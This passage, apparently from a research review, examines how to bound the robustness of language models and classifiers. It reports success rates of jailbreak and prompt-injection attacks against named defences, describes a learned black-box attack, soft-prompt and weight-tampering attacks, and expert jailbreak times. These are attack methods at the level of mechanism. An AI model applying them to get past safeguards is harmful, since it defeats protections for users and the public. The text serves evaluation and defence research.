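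The certificates also don't cover the attack in the earlier tests, which controlled 20 tokens. With 20 replacements, $\beta^d$ is below one in a trillion, and masking guarantees nothing. So the only proven lower bound for a random defence under that attack is zero, while the upper bound is between 62% and 88%. A larger radius would not close the gap by itself, because the tests measured a chatbot's refusals and the certificate covers a detector's labels. Chen and colleagues show how to certify the chatbot's replies directly, but consider the guarantees too weak to be practical. Their certificates also don't cover inserted or deleted tokens, or long handwritten prompts.

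### Search, reinforcement learning and people

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Some protect against jailbreaks and others against *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in a text, such as an email, that a model will read while working for a user. For each defence, they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work.

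They used four kinds of attack. The gradient attack was standard GCG. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model proposes a prompt, receives the reply and a score, and tries again for five rounds, with training between sessions to favour what scored well. The search attack keeps a pool of promising prompts and uses a language model to rewrite them. The fourth was a human attack, in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. The table shows the best result of an automated attack on each defence.

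| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Search | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
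| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Search | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | Search | 95% |

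The rates give tight upper bounds on robustness. For most of the twelve defences, robustness on the tested tasks is between 0% and 10%. PIGuard is the exception, with an upper bound of 29%. The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because they faced different tasks.

The search attack against MELON succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked, and 95% of the time with a full description of the method and its implementation. Neither version used gradients.

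Nasr and colleagues regard current gradient attacks on text as unreliable and generally recommend the other three kinds of attack. But their results contain only one direct comparison, on RPO, where the success rates were nearly the same: 96% for GCG and 98% for reinforcement learning.

The evidence for human attackers is stronger. People beat all 40 of the competition's challenges. On a selected subset of tasks and defences, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, and the competitors collectively succeeded 100% of the time. The 100% figure pools hundreds of people's attempts, so it doesn't show that a typical competitor was better than the search. But pooling is right for an upper bound, because one success by anyone proves that a case can be broken. With image classifiers, by contrast, simple gradient methods find failures far more reliably than people do.

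### Does white-box access still give the tightest bound?

In principle, the best white-box attacker is at least as strong as any black-box attacker, because it can also run every black-box attack. Researchers studying image classifiers could often use "white-box" as shorthand for a strong gradient attack, but that shorthand is misleading for text. In their survey, Xu and colleagues compare 34 jailbreak methods, of which only six need white-box access.

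A black-box attack shows how far a standard white-box test can overestimate a model's robustness. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) describes Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), which trains one language model to attack another. The attacking model writes prompts, the target replies, and an automated judge scores how harmful each reply is. Training makes the attacking model more likely to write prompts like those that scored highest, and the cycle repeats. The method needs only the target's replies, so it also works on a system that combines a model with filters.

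The experiment used 60 harmful requests for training and another 40 for testing. Each attack could draw up to 512 replies per request, and it succeeded on a request if any reply scored above 0.8 out of 1. The table gives success rates on the 60 training requests. The last three models in the table had extra training to resist attacks.

| Target | GCG (white-box) | Best other attack | IHO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
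| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 73% | 73% |
| Llama-3-8B with Circuit Breakers | 0% | 32% | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 10% | 22% | 55% |
| Llama-3-8B with continuous adversarial training | 2% | 42% | 57% |

GCG alone would have given an upper bound of 100% on the robustness of Circuit Breakers. IHO lowered the bound to 38%, and to 28% on the 40 requests it had not trained on. Nasr and colleagues had already reached 100% success against Circuit Breakers with reinforcement learning, on other requests. GCG did best against models without extra training and had little success against the three models with it. This version of GCG was not adapted to the defences, so a better gradient attack might have succeeded more often.

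Limbach and colleagues also attacked GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model behind an undisclosed filter. The strongest earlier attack they tried succeeded on 27.5% of requests. IHO succeeded on 85% after training against that system and on 92.5% after training only against Qwen2.5-32B. They suggest that Qwen2.5-32B, the easier target, gave IHO more successes to learn from. Transfer worked less well between models that differed greatly in robustness.

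Chatbots do not yet have a standard test like AutoAttack for image classifiers, and IHO is presented as a step towards one. It would also be a useful addition to a white-box evaluation. The safest upper bound on robustness comes from combining the results of gradient, search and learned attacks for each request.

### How much of the success is judge error?

All these bounds assume that the successes are real. An attack that trains against an automated judge may learn to fool both the chatbot and the judge, and a stronger optimiser is likely to find more of the judge's mistakes. Nasr and colleagues saw this happen and checked all their successes by hand.

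Limbach and colleagues used a second automated judge and a human check. One author read a random sample of replies that the judge had scored as harmful, without knowing which attack or defence had produced them. The share that really were harmful gives the judge's precision, $\hat p$. If the judge flagged $K$ replies to a request, they estimate the chance that at least one was harmful as

$$1-(1-\hat p)^{K}$$

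and average this over the requests. With a precision of 30% and three flagged replies, for example, a request counts as 66% broken instead of fully broken.

The correction showed that the automated judge had overstated success rates by up to 213%, so at worst the reported rate was about three times the corrected one. If an error that large applied to IHO's 62% against Circuit Breakers, the true rate would be about 20% and the upper bound on robustness would be 80%, not 38%. The corrected rates may still be too high, because the formula treats the judge's errors as independent, while a judge that misclassifies one reply to a request will often make the same mistake on similar replies.

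After the correction, IHO's success rate was still well above that of the strongest rival attack. The comparison with GCG on Circuit Breakers is more reliable, because the judge found no successes for GCG. False positives can only raise a measured success rate, so IHO did better than GCG as long as some of its successes were real.

Chen and colleagues' figures have no such correction. Their judge looked only for listed refusal phrases, so it would count a nonsensical reply, or a refusal in unusual words, as a successful attack. "0% robust" therefore means only that no reply contained a listed phrase. The fall from nearly 100% to nearly 0% is probably too large for such errors to explain fully.

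Some tasks don't need such a judge. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on school mathematics problems, where a failure is a wrong answer. Some of the models reason in internal vectors instead of written steps. The attacker used GCG, which is guided by gradients, to find a five-token prefix that left the problem itself unchanged. The accuracy of one such model, CODI, fell from 56% to 3.89%, which shows that gradients can work on text. CODI's worst-case accuracy on those problems is therefore between 0% and 3.89%.

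Llama 3.2, which writes out its reasoning, fell only from 40.67% to 25.33% under the same attack. It may be more robust than CODI, or GCG may have missed more of its failing prefixes, and no certificate exists to settle which.

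## What do attacks on a model's embeddings or weights show about attacks through its input?

Someone who runs a language model on their own hardware can attack it without searching for a harmful text, by changing the embeddings that represent the tokens, the activations that each layer passes to the next, or the weights (the parameters set by training). A customer who can only type prompts can't change any of these. Whether a successful attack proves anything about the customer's attacks depends on which of them the attacker changed.

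### A larger permitted set

For a request $x$, let $T(x)$ be the texts an attacker may submit and $E(x)$ the sequences of embeddings. Every text has its own sequence of embeddings, so if the attacker may put any vector in any position, $E(x)$ contains all of $T(x)$ and much more. With $c$ again 1 for an input handled correctly and 0 for a failure,

$$\min_{e\in E(x)} c(e)\;\le\;\min_{t\in T(x)} c(t).$$

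Averaged over the test set, a model's worst-case robustness over embeddings is at most its worst-case robustness over texts. A successful embedding attack gives an upper bound on worst-case robustness over embeddings, but worst-case robustness over texts may be higher than that bound.

Suppose that a model has only two tokens, A and B, and that each embedding is a single number, 0 for A and 1 for B. The model handles an input $z$ correctly if its margin is positive:

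$$m(z)=|z-0.5|-0.1.$$

The margin is 0.4 at both tokens, so no text makes this model fail. An attacker who can submit any number from 0 to 1 starts at A, moves in the direction that lowers the margin and reaches 0.5, where the margin is −0.1. Worst-case robustness is therefore 0% over the whole line and 100% over the two tokens. Rounding a failing point to the nearest token doesn't help the attacker, because both tokens are safe.

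If the margin were $|z-0.5|+0.05$ instead, it would be at least 0.05 everywhere on the line. A proof of that would cover A and B without anyone testing them.

A failed search doesn't prove that either set is free of failures. An attacker who tries only 0.2 and 0.7 on the original model finds no failure, although every point from 0.4 to 0.6 fails. On a different model that failed only above 0.95, the same two tries would miss the failure at token B, which any user could type.

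| Result of the embedding test | What it proves about texts |
| --- | --- |
| A failing point that is the embedding of a permitted text | That text makes the model fail. |
| A failing point that matches no text | Nothing |
| No failing point found | Nothing |
| A certificate for every permitted embedding | No permitted text makes the model fail. |

A certificate for the larger set of attacks applies to the smaller set only if the larger set contains it. A proof that covers any single vector added after the request would not cover a suffix of 20 tokens or a request that the attacker has reworded.

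*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) describes a certificate of this kind for text classifiers. Its interval bounds cover the embeddings of all the allowed substitutes for each word, but they also contain vectors that match no word, so the proof can fail on a text that is safe. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the method gave no usable result for the language model BERT, because the bounds grow exponentially with the number of layers.

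### Soft prompts

A *soft prompt* is a row of vectors that an attacker optimises and inserts where the embeddings of real tokens would go. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) tested such attacks on four open models with about seven billion parameters each. They left the weights and the harmful request unchanged, added one to 20 vectors after the request, and used gradients to make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. They set no limit on how far the vectors could be from those of real tokens.

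Optimising the vectors separately for each request made the attack succeed on every request for three of the models, and on at least 99.4% for the fourth, Vicuna. A request counted as broken if any reply during the search passed the test. Counting only the first attempt that produced the agreeable opening lowered the rate from 100% to 68.5% in one case. The test checked only for refusal phrases, so some of the successes may be false.

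Schwinn and colleagues cite a 56% success rate against Llama 2 for GCG, which has to find real tokens. Llama 2's robustness to text attacks is therefore at most 44%, while its robustness to embedding attacks is at most about 0%. The embedding result can't show whether any text would succeed on the requests where GCG failed.

Soft prompts can also reveal knowledge that developers tried to remove. Schwinn and colleagues wrote 55 questions about Harry Potter to test a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to forget the books. The ordinary model answered 34.5% correctly and the altered one 3.6%. With soft prompts, the altered model answered 30.9% correctly at least once. Asking it each question 100 times, with unchanged embeddings and a setting that made its answers more random, produced at least one correct answer to 27.8%. This second result is direct evidence about ordinary prompts,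 at least where users can choose the setting. Both methods allowed many attempts per question, so some correct answers may have been guesses.

### From a vector back to text

An attacker who finds a soft prompt that makes a model fail can try to turn it into text by replacing each vector with the nearest token, but the resulting text may behave quite differently. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) proposes that any text prompt has vectors close to it that make a model do some unrelated task well. If so, the nearest text is a poor guide to what a soft prompt does.

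Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailBound*, measured how much of an embedding attack's effect remains after the embeddings are converted to text. They started from written jailbreak prompts and optimised some of the embeddings, with a penalty for moving far from the starting point. They then replaced each altered embedding with the token whose embedding pointed in the most similar direction, and sent the resulting text to the model as ordinary input.

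They compared the two forms of the attack on Qwen2.5-14B, using prompts from three sources and two versions of the search. On average, 37.1% of the attacks succeeded as embeddings and 30.3% as text. The drop in success rate ranged from 2 to almost 12 percentage points. In one case, a request for satire about social status, the judge rated the reply to the embeddings unsafe, but the model refused the converted text.

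Only the text results count towards a bound on text attacks. If these averages came from a single set of requests, robustness would be at most 62.9% over embeddings and at most 69.7% over texts. The small average loss may not apply to other soft prompts, because Wu and colleagues kept their vectors fairly close to real tokens, whereas Schwinn and colleagues did not restrict theirs. Some of the converted attacks might also have worked before any optimisation, since the starting prompts were already jailbreaks. In the main test on the same model, those prompts alone succeeded 12% to 20% of the time.

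*Activation steering* adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to stop it refusing. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under assumptions about how developers initialise and train the model, the probability that any prompt produces exactly the steered activations is zero. A model can receive only finitely many prompts of limited length, and these produce finitely many points in a continuous space, so a shift in some direction is very unlikely to land exactly on one of them. The proof covers the most common way of computing the steering vector.

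They therefore warn against treating successful steering as evidence that a prompt could do the same. The warning is sound, but the theorem rules out only prompts that produce identical activations, so it doesn't show that the model is safe from prompts. A jailbreak needs only a harmful reply, and a prompt whose activations are close to the steered ones, or quite different, might produce the same reply.

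### Changing the weights tests a different model

An attacker who changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ and then gets a harmful reply has found a failing input for $\theta'$. The original model may still handle that input correctly. In the example with two tokens, changing the constant in the margin from 0.1 to 0.6 would make both A and B fail, but we would learn nothing about the model with the original constant.

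The argument about larger sets still applies if the attacker may choose both the weights and the text. The attacker can leave the weights unchanged, so the best attack of this kind is at least as strong as the best attack through text alone. But in practice, testers usually change the weights and then ask ordinary questions, so they don't search the texts that might break the original model. Further training can also add information the model lacked, which no prompt could have brought out beforehand. Only experiments can establish a link between such tests and attacks through the input.

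### How well tampering predicts input attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, looked for such a link in 65 versions of Llama-3-8B. All had been trained to forget hazardous biology. The team trained 64 of them, using eight methods, and took the other from earlier research. They ran five attacks through the input of each version and six that changed its embeddings, activations or weights, then measured how many multiple-choice biology questions it answered correctly. The input attacks had not been used in the forgetting training, so they stood in for attacks a developer doesn't foresee.

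The table shows the accuracy of the original model and of three versions. Each score is for the strongest attack of its type.

| Model | No attack | Input attack | Tampering attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original Llama-3-8B | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation Rerouting looks almost immune to the input attacks, yet further training recovered most of the lost knowledge. Tamper Attack Resistance was more robust, but the model trained with it had lost much of its general ability and often struggled to write fluently.

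The better of two kinds of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 versions. Against an attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept private from most of the team, the figure was 60 of 65. Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can give a conservative estimate of how well unforeseen input attacks will do. (Their list of contributions mentions over-estimating robustness, but the results show fine-tuning over-estimating vulnerability.)

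The estimate was too low for one version in the first comparison and five in the second, so it is not a bound. It can also be far too high. With Representation Rerouting, tampering raised accuracy by 40 percentage points, while the best input attack raised it by two. The 65 versions are not independent, because they all come from the same original model and 64 of them are snapshots from eight training runs.

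Gentler changes better predicted which versions were more vulnerable. The success of the input attacks correlated with the success of attacking embeddings and activations, removing some of the weights, and training on harmless text. The correlations were weaker for the institute's attack, and only those for removing weights and training on harmless text remained clear. Che and colleagues also used the results of some attacks to predict how well the strongest input attack would work on each version. With four attacks as predictors, including tampering attacks raised the correlation between predicted and actual success from 0.77 to 0.83.

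The team repeated the experiment with jailbreaks on nine models. Fine-tuning beat the five input attacks on every model except one trained to comply with everything. But it did not generally beat Cascade, a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation. So fine-tuning gave a conservative estimate for the fairly weak input attacks but not for a strong one.

Tests that take less compute than an embedding attack may predict the success of input attacks just as well. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) attacked 33 small models with six text-based methods, trying 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests, and checked whether quick tests ranked the models in the same order. Across model families, an embedding attack gave a rank correlation of at most 0.90. Sending the harmful requests unchanged gave 0.94, although it rarely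 succeeded against the more robust models. With fewer than 50 requests, the embedding attack ranked models better because the unchanged requests often all failed. A high correlation helps a developer choose between models, but it gives no upper bound on how often an attack will succeed against the chosen one.

### When the attacker has the weights

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can change its embeddings, activations and weights. Such changes are then part of the real threat model, and a successful attack gives a valid upper bound on the model's robustness without having to be converted to text. The same is true if the weights are stolen or, within the limits of the service, if a company lets customers fine-tune its model. Developers have not always tested for this kind of tampering. According to Che and colleagues, Meta's published accounts of its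 safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3 mention no tampering attacks. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of these attacks and measurements, and notes that the best open models are only several months behind the best closed ones.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that testing an open release should include the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of millions of dollars.

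Wallace and colleagues trained the model until it refused nearly 0% of unsafe requests, without making it less capable. Its refusals therefore offer almost no protection against an attacker who can train it. The risk then depends on how much harm the model could help someone do, so Wallace and colleagues also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with its own o3, which it had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a "High" model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned model scored one point above a version of o3 without refusals on one of four internal biology tests and below it on the other three. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than the open model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. In cybersecurity,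 the extra training made little difference, and the model stayed below o3. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either field, and the company released the weights.

Despite the title, these scores show what one skilled team achieved, which is a lower bound on what an attacker could get from the model. Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short of the maximum because their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also did not fine-tune the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. That supports the claim that the release added little risk beyond existing open models, but it doesn't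 make the estimate of gpt-oss's own maximum more certain.

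## What does a worst-case result say about a deployed system?

Suppose a company has certificates for 65% of its test pictures, covering changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. The certificates guarantee that real attackers will also fail on at least 65% of these pictures, but only if the attackers stay within that limit and the company runs the same system it tested.

If both conditions hold, any altered picture that fools the classifier in use is a failing member of the permitted set. The worst-case measure has already counted the original picture as broken, so real attackers can't break any others. If $R_{\text{practical}}$ is the share of the same pictures on which real attackers fail, then

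$$R_{\text{cert}}\;\le\;R_{\text{worst}}\;\le\;R_{\text{practical}}.$$

If either condition fails, practical robustness may be lower than worst-case robustness. Even when both hold, a successful laboratory attack gives no lower bound on practical robustness. If the attack breaks 90% of the pictures, worst-case robustness is at most 10%, but real attackers might break 80% of them or none.

### Attackers who need not make small changes

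In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found no compelling example of a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could see. Most of the attackers they describe have far more freedom.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
| --- | --- |
| A change that no person can detect | No compelling example found |
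| Any change that keeps the content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks genuine to people nearby | Wearing a disguise to get past face-recognition cameras and guards |
| Anything that carries the payload | Sending spam, or malware that still works |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

People who stream a boxing match illegally may crop the picture or film a television screen. These changes are large and obvious, but viewers don't mind as long as they can watch the fight.

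Researchers often motivate their work with an attacker who alters a stop sign slightly so that self-driving cars ignore it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and always works. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a safe car has to cope with missing ones, and a certificate for small pixel changes doesn't show that it can.

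Worst-case robustness is also an average over given inputs, but many attackers can choose which input to start from. In one of Gilmer and colleagues' examples, a group of banned people wants to get any one member past the cameras. Suppose worst-case robustness is 90%, so one face in ten has a disguise that works. If the group has ten members, and whether one has a working disguise is independent of whether the others do, the chance that at least one can get in is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%.

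Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, defend the focus on small changes for a different reason. Even if no person is watching, a program may screen for unusual inputs, and it can detect larger changes more easily. In their tests, the share of altered pictures that both fooled the classifier and evaded the detector peaked at a moderate size of change. This argument applies to attackers who start from an ordinary picture and face a good detector.

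Carlini and colleagues accept that limits on pixel changes don't match real threats well, but value them because they are precise. They add that if a model fails within such a limit, it will almost certainly fail under more realistic rules too. This is a reason to expect failing inputs to exist, but it doesn't show that anyone will look for them.

### The model is only part of the system

The second condition fails when a company tests a model alone and then runs it as part of something larger. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, describe how Facebook filters spam. A post has to get through four layers:

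- The first looks for signs of automation, such as many requests in a short time.
- The second checks whether the account or access token is genuine.
- The third looks for behaviour that differs from that of ordinary users.
- The fourth examines the content, and contains the kind of classifier that research papers usually attack.

A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible. Facebook may remove the post, ban the account, ask for proof that the user is human, or wait before acting, and the same post can get different responses at different times. If an attacker could defeat the content classifier every time, the classifier's worst-case robustness would be zero, but the system might still be highly robust in practice because other layers could stop nearly all of the attacker's posts.

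Extra components can also create weaknesses. Apruzzese and colleagues mention an attack on the step that resizes pictures before classification. Resizing turns the picture into one of something else, which the classifier then labels correctly. A certificate for the classifier alone would not cover this attack. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences, and found that only 20% included experiments on real systems.

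They also examined what attackers do in practice. A security company gave them data from its detector for phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was unsure about 9,174 pages that imitated 40 commonly targeted sites. Two of the researchers went through about half of these and stopped when they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). Phishers have used some of these methods for decades.

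None of the tricks requires gradients, though Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that you can't tell from a finished page how its author made it. The sample is also limited to pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would miss any page that an attacker had optimised until the detector classified it as harmless with high confidence.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly holds that real attackers have no access to the gradients of a deployed network-intrusion detector, and repeats an earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade such a detector. But attackers without gradients can still search systematically. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests they could try random changes and keep the best. Chen and colleagues' attack on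 a chatbot behind a filter worked better with this kind of random search than with gradients.

### Should a defence withstand an attacker who knows everything?

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the rule, now called *Kerckhoffs's principle*, that only a cryptographic system's key should have to stay secret. Relying on a secret design instead is called "security through obscurity". Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They consider it unreasonable to assume that a defence's method will stay secret, even when attackers have only black-box access.

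A secret design is also slow to replace. Suppose that a secret leaks, on average, a year after the company starts using it, and that the company notices immediately. If the secret is a key that takes a day to replace, attackers can exploit the leak about 0.3% of the time. If the secret is the defence's design, and a new one takes six months to build, they can exploit the leak a third of the time.

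Once a company publishes a model's weights, attackers can inspect them directly, and the company can't patch a weakness in the copies that other people run. If the weights are private, attackers can practise on a substitute model, which was enough for the jailbreak method IHO to succeed on most requests to a commercial chatbot.

Miller and colleagues reject the white-box standard. They believe that in security-sensitive settings, an attacker would need an insider to learn everything about an undisclosed defence. Companies have other protections against insiders, such as limiting who can see the design and watching for suspicious behaviour. They argue that a fair test would include those protections. They also suspect that no defence could both stop a fully informed attacker nearly every time and keep false alarms rare.

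They accept that an attacker can often learn a good copy of the classifier by sending queries or training on similar data. They therefore prefer to test against an attacker who knows the classifier but not the *detector*, the program that looks for altered inputs. The detector is harder to copy because the attacker may never learn when it has raised an alarm, but this holds only if the system hides its alarms. A chatbot that refuses a request as soon as a filter flags it reveals the alarm, whereas Facebook's delayed and varied responses reveal much less.

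In tests on CIFAR-10, at most about 13% of altered pictures got past both programs when the attacker knew only the classifier, compared with a peak of about 25% in a white-box test, where the attacker knew both. Keeping the second program secret therefore roughly halved the attacker's peak success rate. Both figures come from particular attacks, so better attacks might have succeeded more often.

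Miller and colleagues also suggest that a system could choose at random among several defences for each input, so that even an insider could not predict the choice. The white-box standard already allows a defence to make random choices that the attacker cannot predict, and an attacker can resubmit the same picture until the system picks a defence that the picture defeats. Miller and colleagues reply that the extra submissions make more work for the attacker.

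The same reply applies to query limits, monitoring and account bans. Papers have reported black-box success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* finds that such attacks work less well against real cloud services. Attacks often submit many slight variations of one picture, so some defences store each user's queries and reject any that look too similar to earlier ones. However, *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) argues that black-box attackers can still defeat these defences.

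The dispute is partly about what a test is for. Carlini and colleagues say that a test of a particular spam filter that attackers can't access directly should look very different from a worst-case test of a self-driving car's vision. In a 2023 talk about their paper, Apruzzese and colleagues added that a defence can be worth having even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because those are the most common. The developer of such a defence can reasonably claim that it stops common attacks, but not that it would still work once attackers knew its details.

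### Counting effort

A worst-case test checks whether any input makes the system fail. For a deployed system, it can be more useful to know how many queries, hours or dollars an attacker needs to find such an input, and whether the company will notice the attempt before it succeeds.

Success rate and query count can rank attacks differently. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. Four teams got every page past every detector, and the organisers ranked them by the number of queries they had sent.

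| Place | Queries | Time until the last submission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 320 | 42 days, two people |
| 3rd | 608 | 12 days, one person |
| 4th | 9,982 | Not stated |

The winners used about half as many queries as the third-placed contestant but took far longer. They spent some of that time waiting to see how few queries their rivals needed, so 42 days overstates the work. The fourth-placed team probably automated its attack, which used many queries but little human effort. The winners' method would be better against a service that charges for queries or limits them, but automation might be better if queries are free and unlimited.

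Research papers rarely include the cost of labour. Only three of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time. They quote a public comment by the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part of cybercrime is building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious common feature, not finding an adversarial example.

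Detection can be included in the same calculation. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, gets the attacker's account banned with probability $b$, and otherwise has no effect. The chance of succeeding before the first ban is

$$\frac{s}{s+b}.$$

If $s$ is 1% and $b$ is 4%, this is 20%. A persistent attacker can open a new account after each ban. If an attempt costs $q$ and an account costs $a$, the average cost of one success is

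$$\frac{q}{s}+a\left(1+\frac{b}{s}\right).$$

If each attempt costs $0.10 and each account costs $20, that comes to $110, compared with $30 if the company never bans anyone. An attacker who expects to gain $50 from a success would therefore give up only if the company bans accounts. Worst-case robustness is zero either way, because at least one prompt works. The formula does not account for attackers learning from their failures, so it probably overstates the cost for skilled ones.

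Prizes give another estimate of the cost of an attack. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues describe, the prize money came to $500 for each challenge beaten. The true cost may have been higher, since most of the hundreds of entrants presumably won little or nothing. Some AI companies run permanent *bounty programmes*, which pay outsiders to report jailbreaks. A claimed reward shows that someone was willing to find a jailbreak for that price, but an unclaimed reward is weaker evidence about cost, because the people able to find a jailbreak may have better-paid work or may prefer to keep it secret.

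### How long it takes to jailbreak a chatbot

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measures safeguards by the time an expert needs to find a *universal jailbreak*, an attack that works across a range of malicious requests. The Institute found one for every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems provided forbidden information almost as accurately as similarly capable models without safeguards would have.

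| Systems or requests compared | Shorter time | Longer time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Two companies' models, biological misuse | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model, other misuse and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| A model with published weights and a well-defended closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

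The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls the change in the first row a roughly 40-fold improvement. That figure compares two systems in one of the most heavily defended areas. The second row shows a tenfold difference between recent models from different companies, so a comparison of two systems is weak evidence of progress across the industry.

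The two tests in the first row also involved different tasks. The ten minutes were enough to find and exploit a weakness that was already public, while the seven hours included inventing a new attack. Part of the increase is therefore because the newer system had no public weakness that was as easy to exploit.

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the Institute, describes a consequence of the third row. A new model can look very robust in its developer's safety report, yet people can still post toxic replies from it soon after release. The report and the posted replies can both be accurate, because companies put most of their effort into protecting against a few kinds of request.

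More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. The Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with the success of attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in attack success. The Institute attributes most of the differences in robustness to how much effort companies put into their defences.

### What extra effort buys

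Both systems in the first row can be jailbroken. If the jailbreaks work for every request on a test list, both systems have a worst-case robustness of zero. The difference between ten minutes and seven hours of work still matters, because fewer people have the skill and patience for the longer task. The Institute expects a novice would need far more than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

Suppose 1,000 people want forbidden information. All of them would spend ten minutes getting it, but only 20 could and would do seven hours of expert work. The stronger safeguards then stop the other 980. But if one of the 20 publishes a jailbreak, the 980 can copy it. Even a single attacker can reuse a jailbreak, and seven hours spread over 1,000 requests is about 25 seconds each.

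A delay can be valuable in itself. The Institute notes that building a model with any given capability gets cheaper over time, so dangerous capabilities will eventually appear in models without good safeguards. Strong safeguards on the leading models can postpone that point and give governments and others time to prepare. They can't do this once a model with published weights has the capability.

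### Why effort figures go out of date

Better attacks don't change a model's worst-case robustness, but they can quickly reduce the effort needed to attack it. If someone published the seven-hour jailbreak, an expert repeating the Institute's test could find and apply it in minutes. Automated attacks can also reduce human work, even if they need more computation. The Institute's figures are for systems released in 2024 and 2025, so they don't show how long an expert would need to break a newer system, or even one of the same systems today.

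Companies can raise the figure again by fixing the weaknesses that attackers reveal. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the defender has a large advantage if the attacker has to move first. For instance, a spam filter's developers can collect the latest spam and train the filter to recognise it. In most research on defences, the defender moves first and never gets another turn. A filter with poor worst-case robustness may therefore work well in practice for years if its developers can update it faster than spammers find new tricks.
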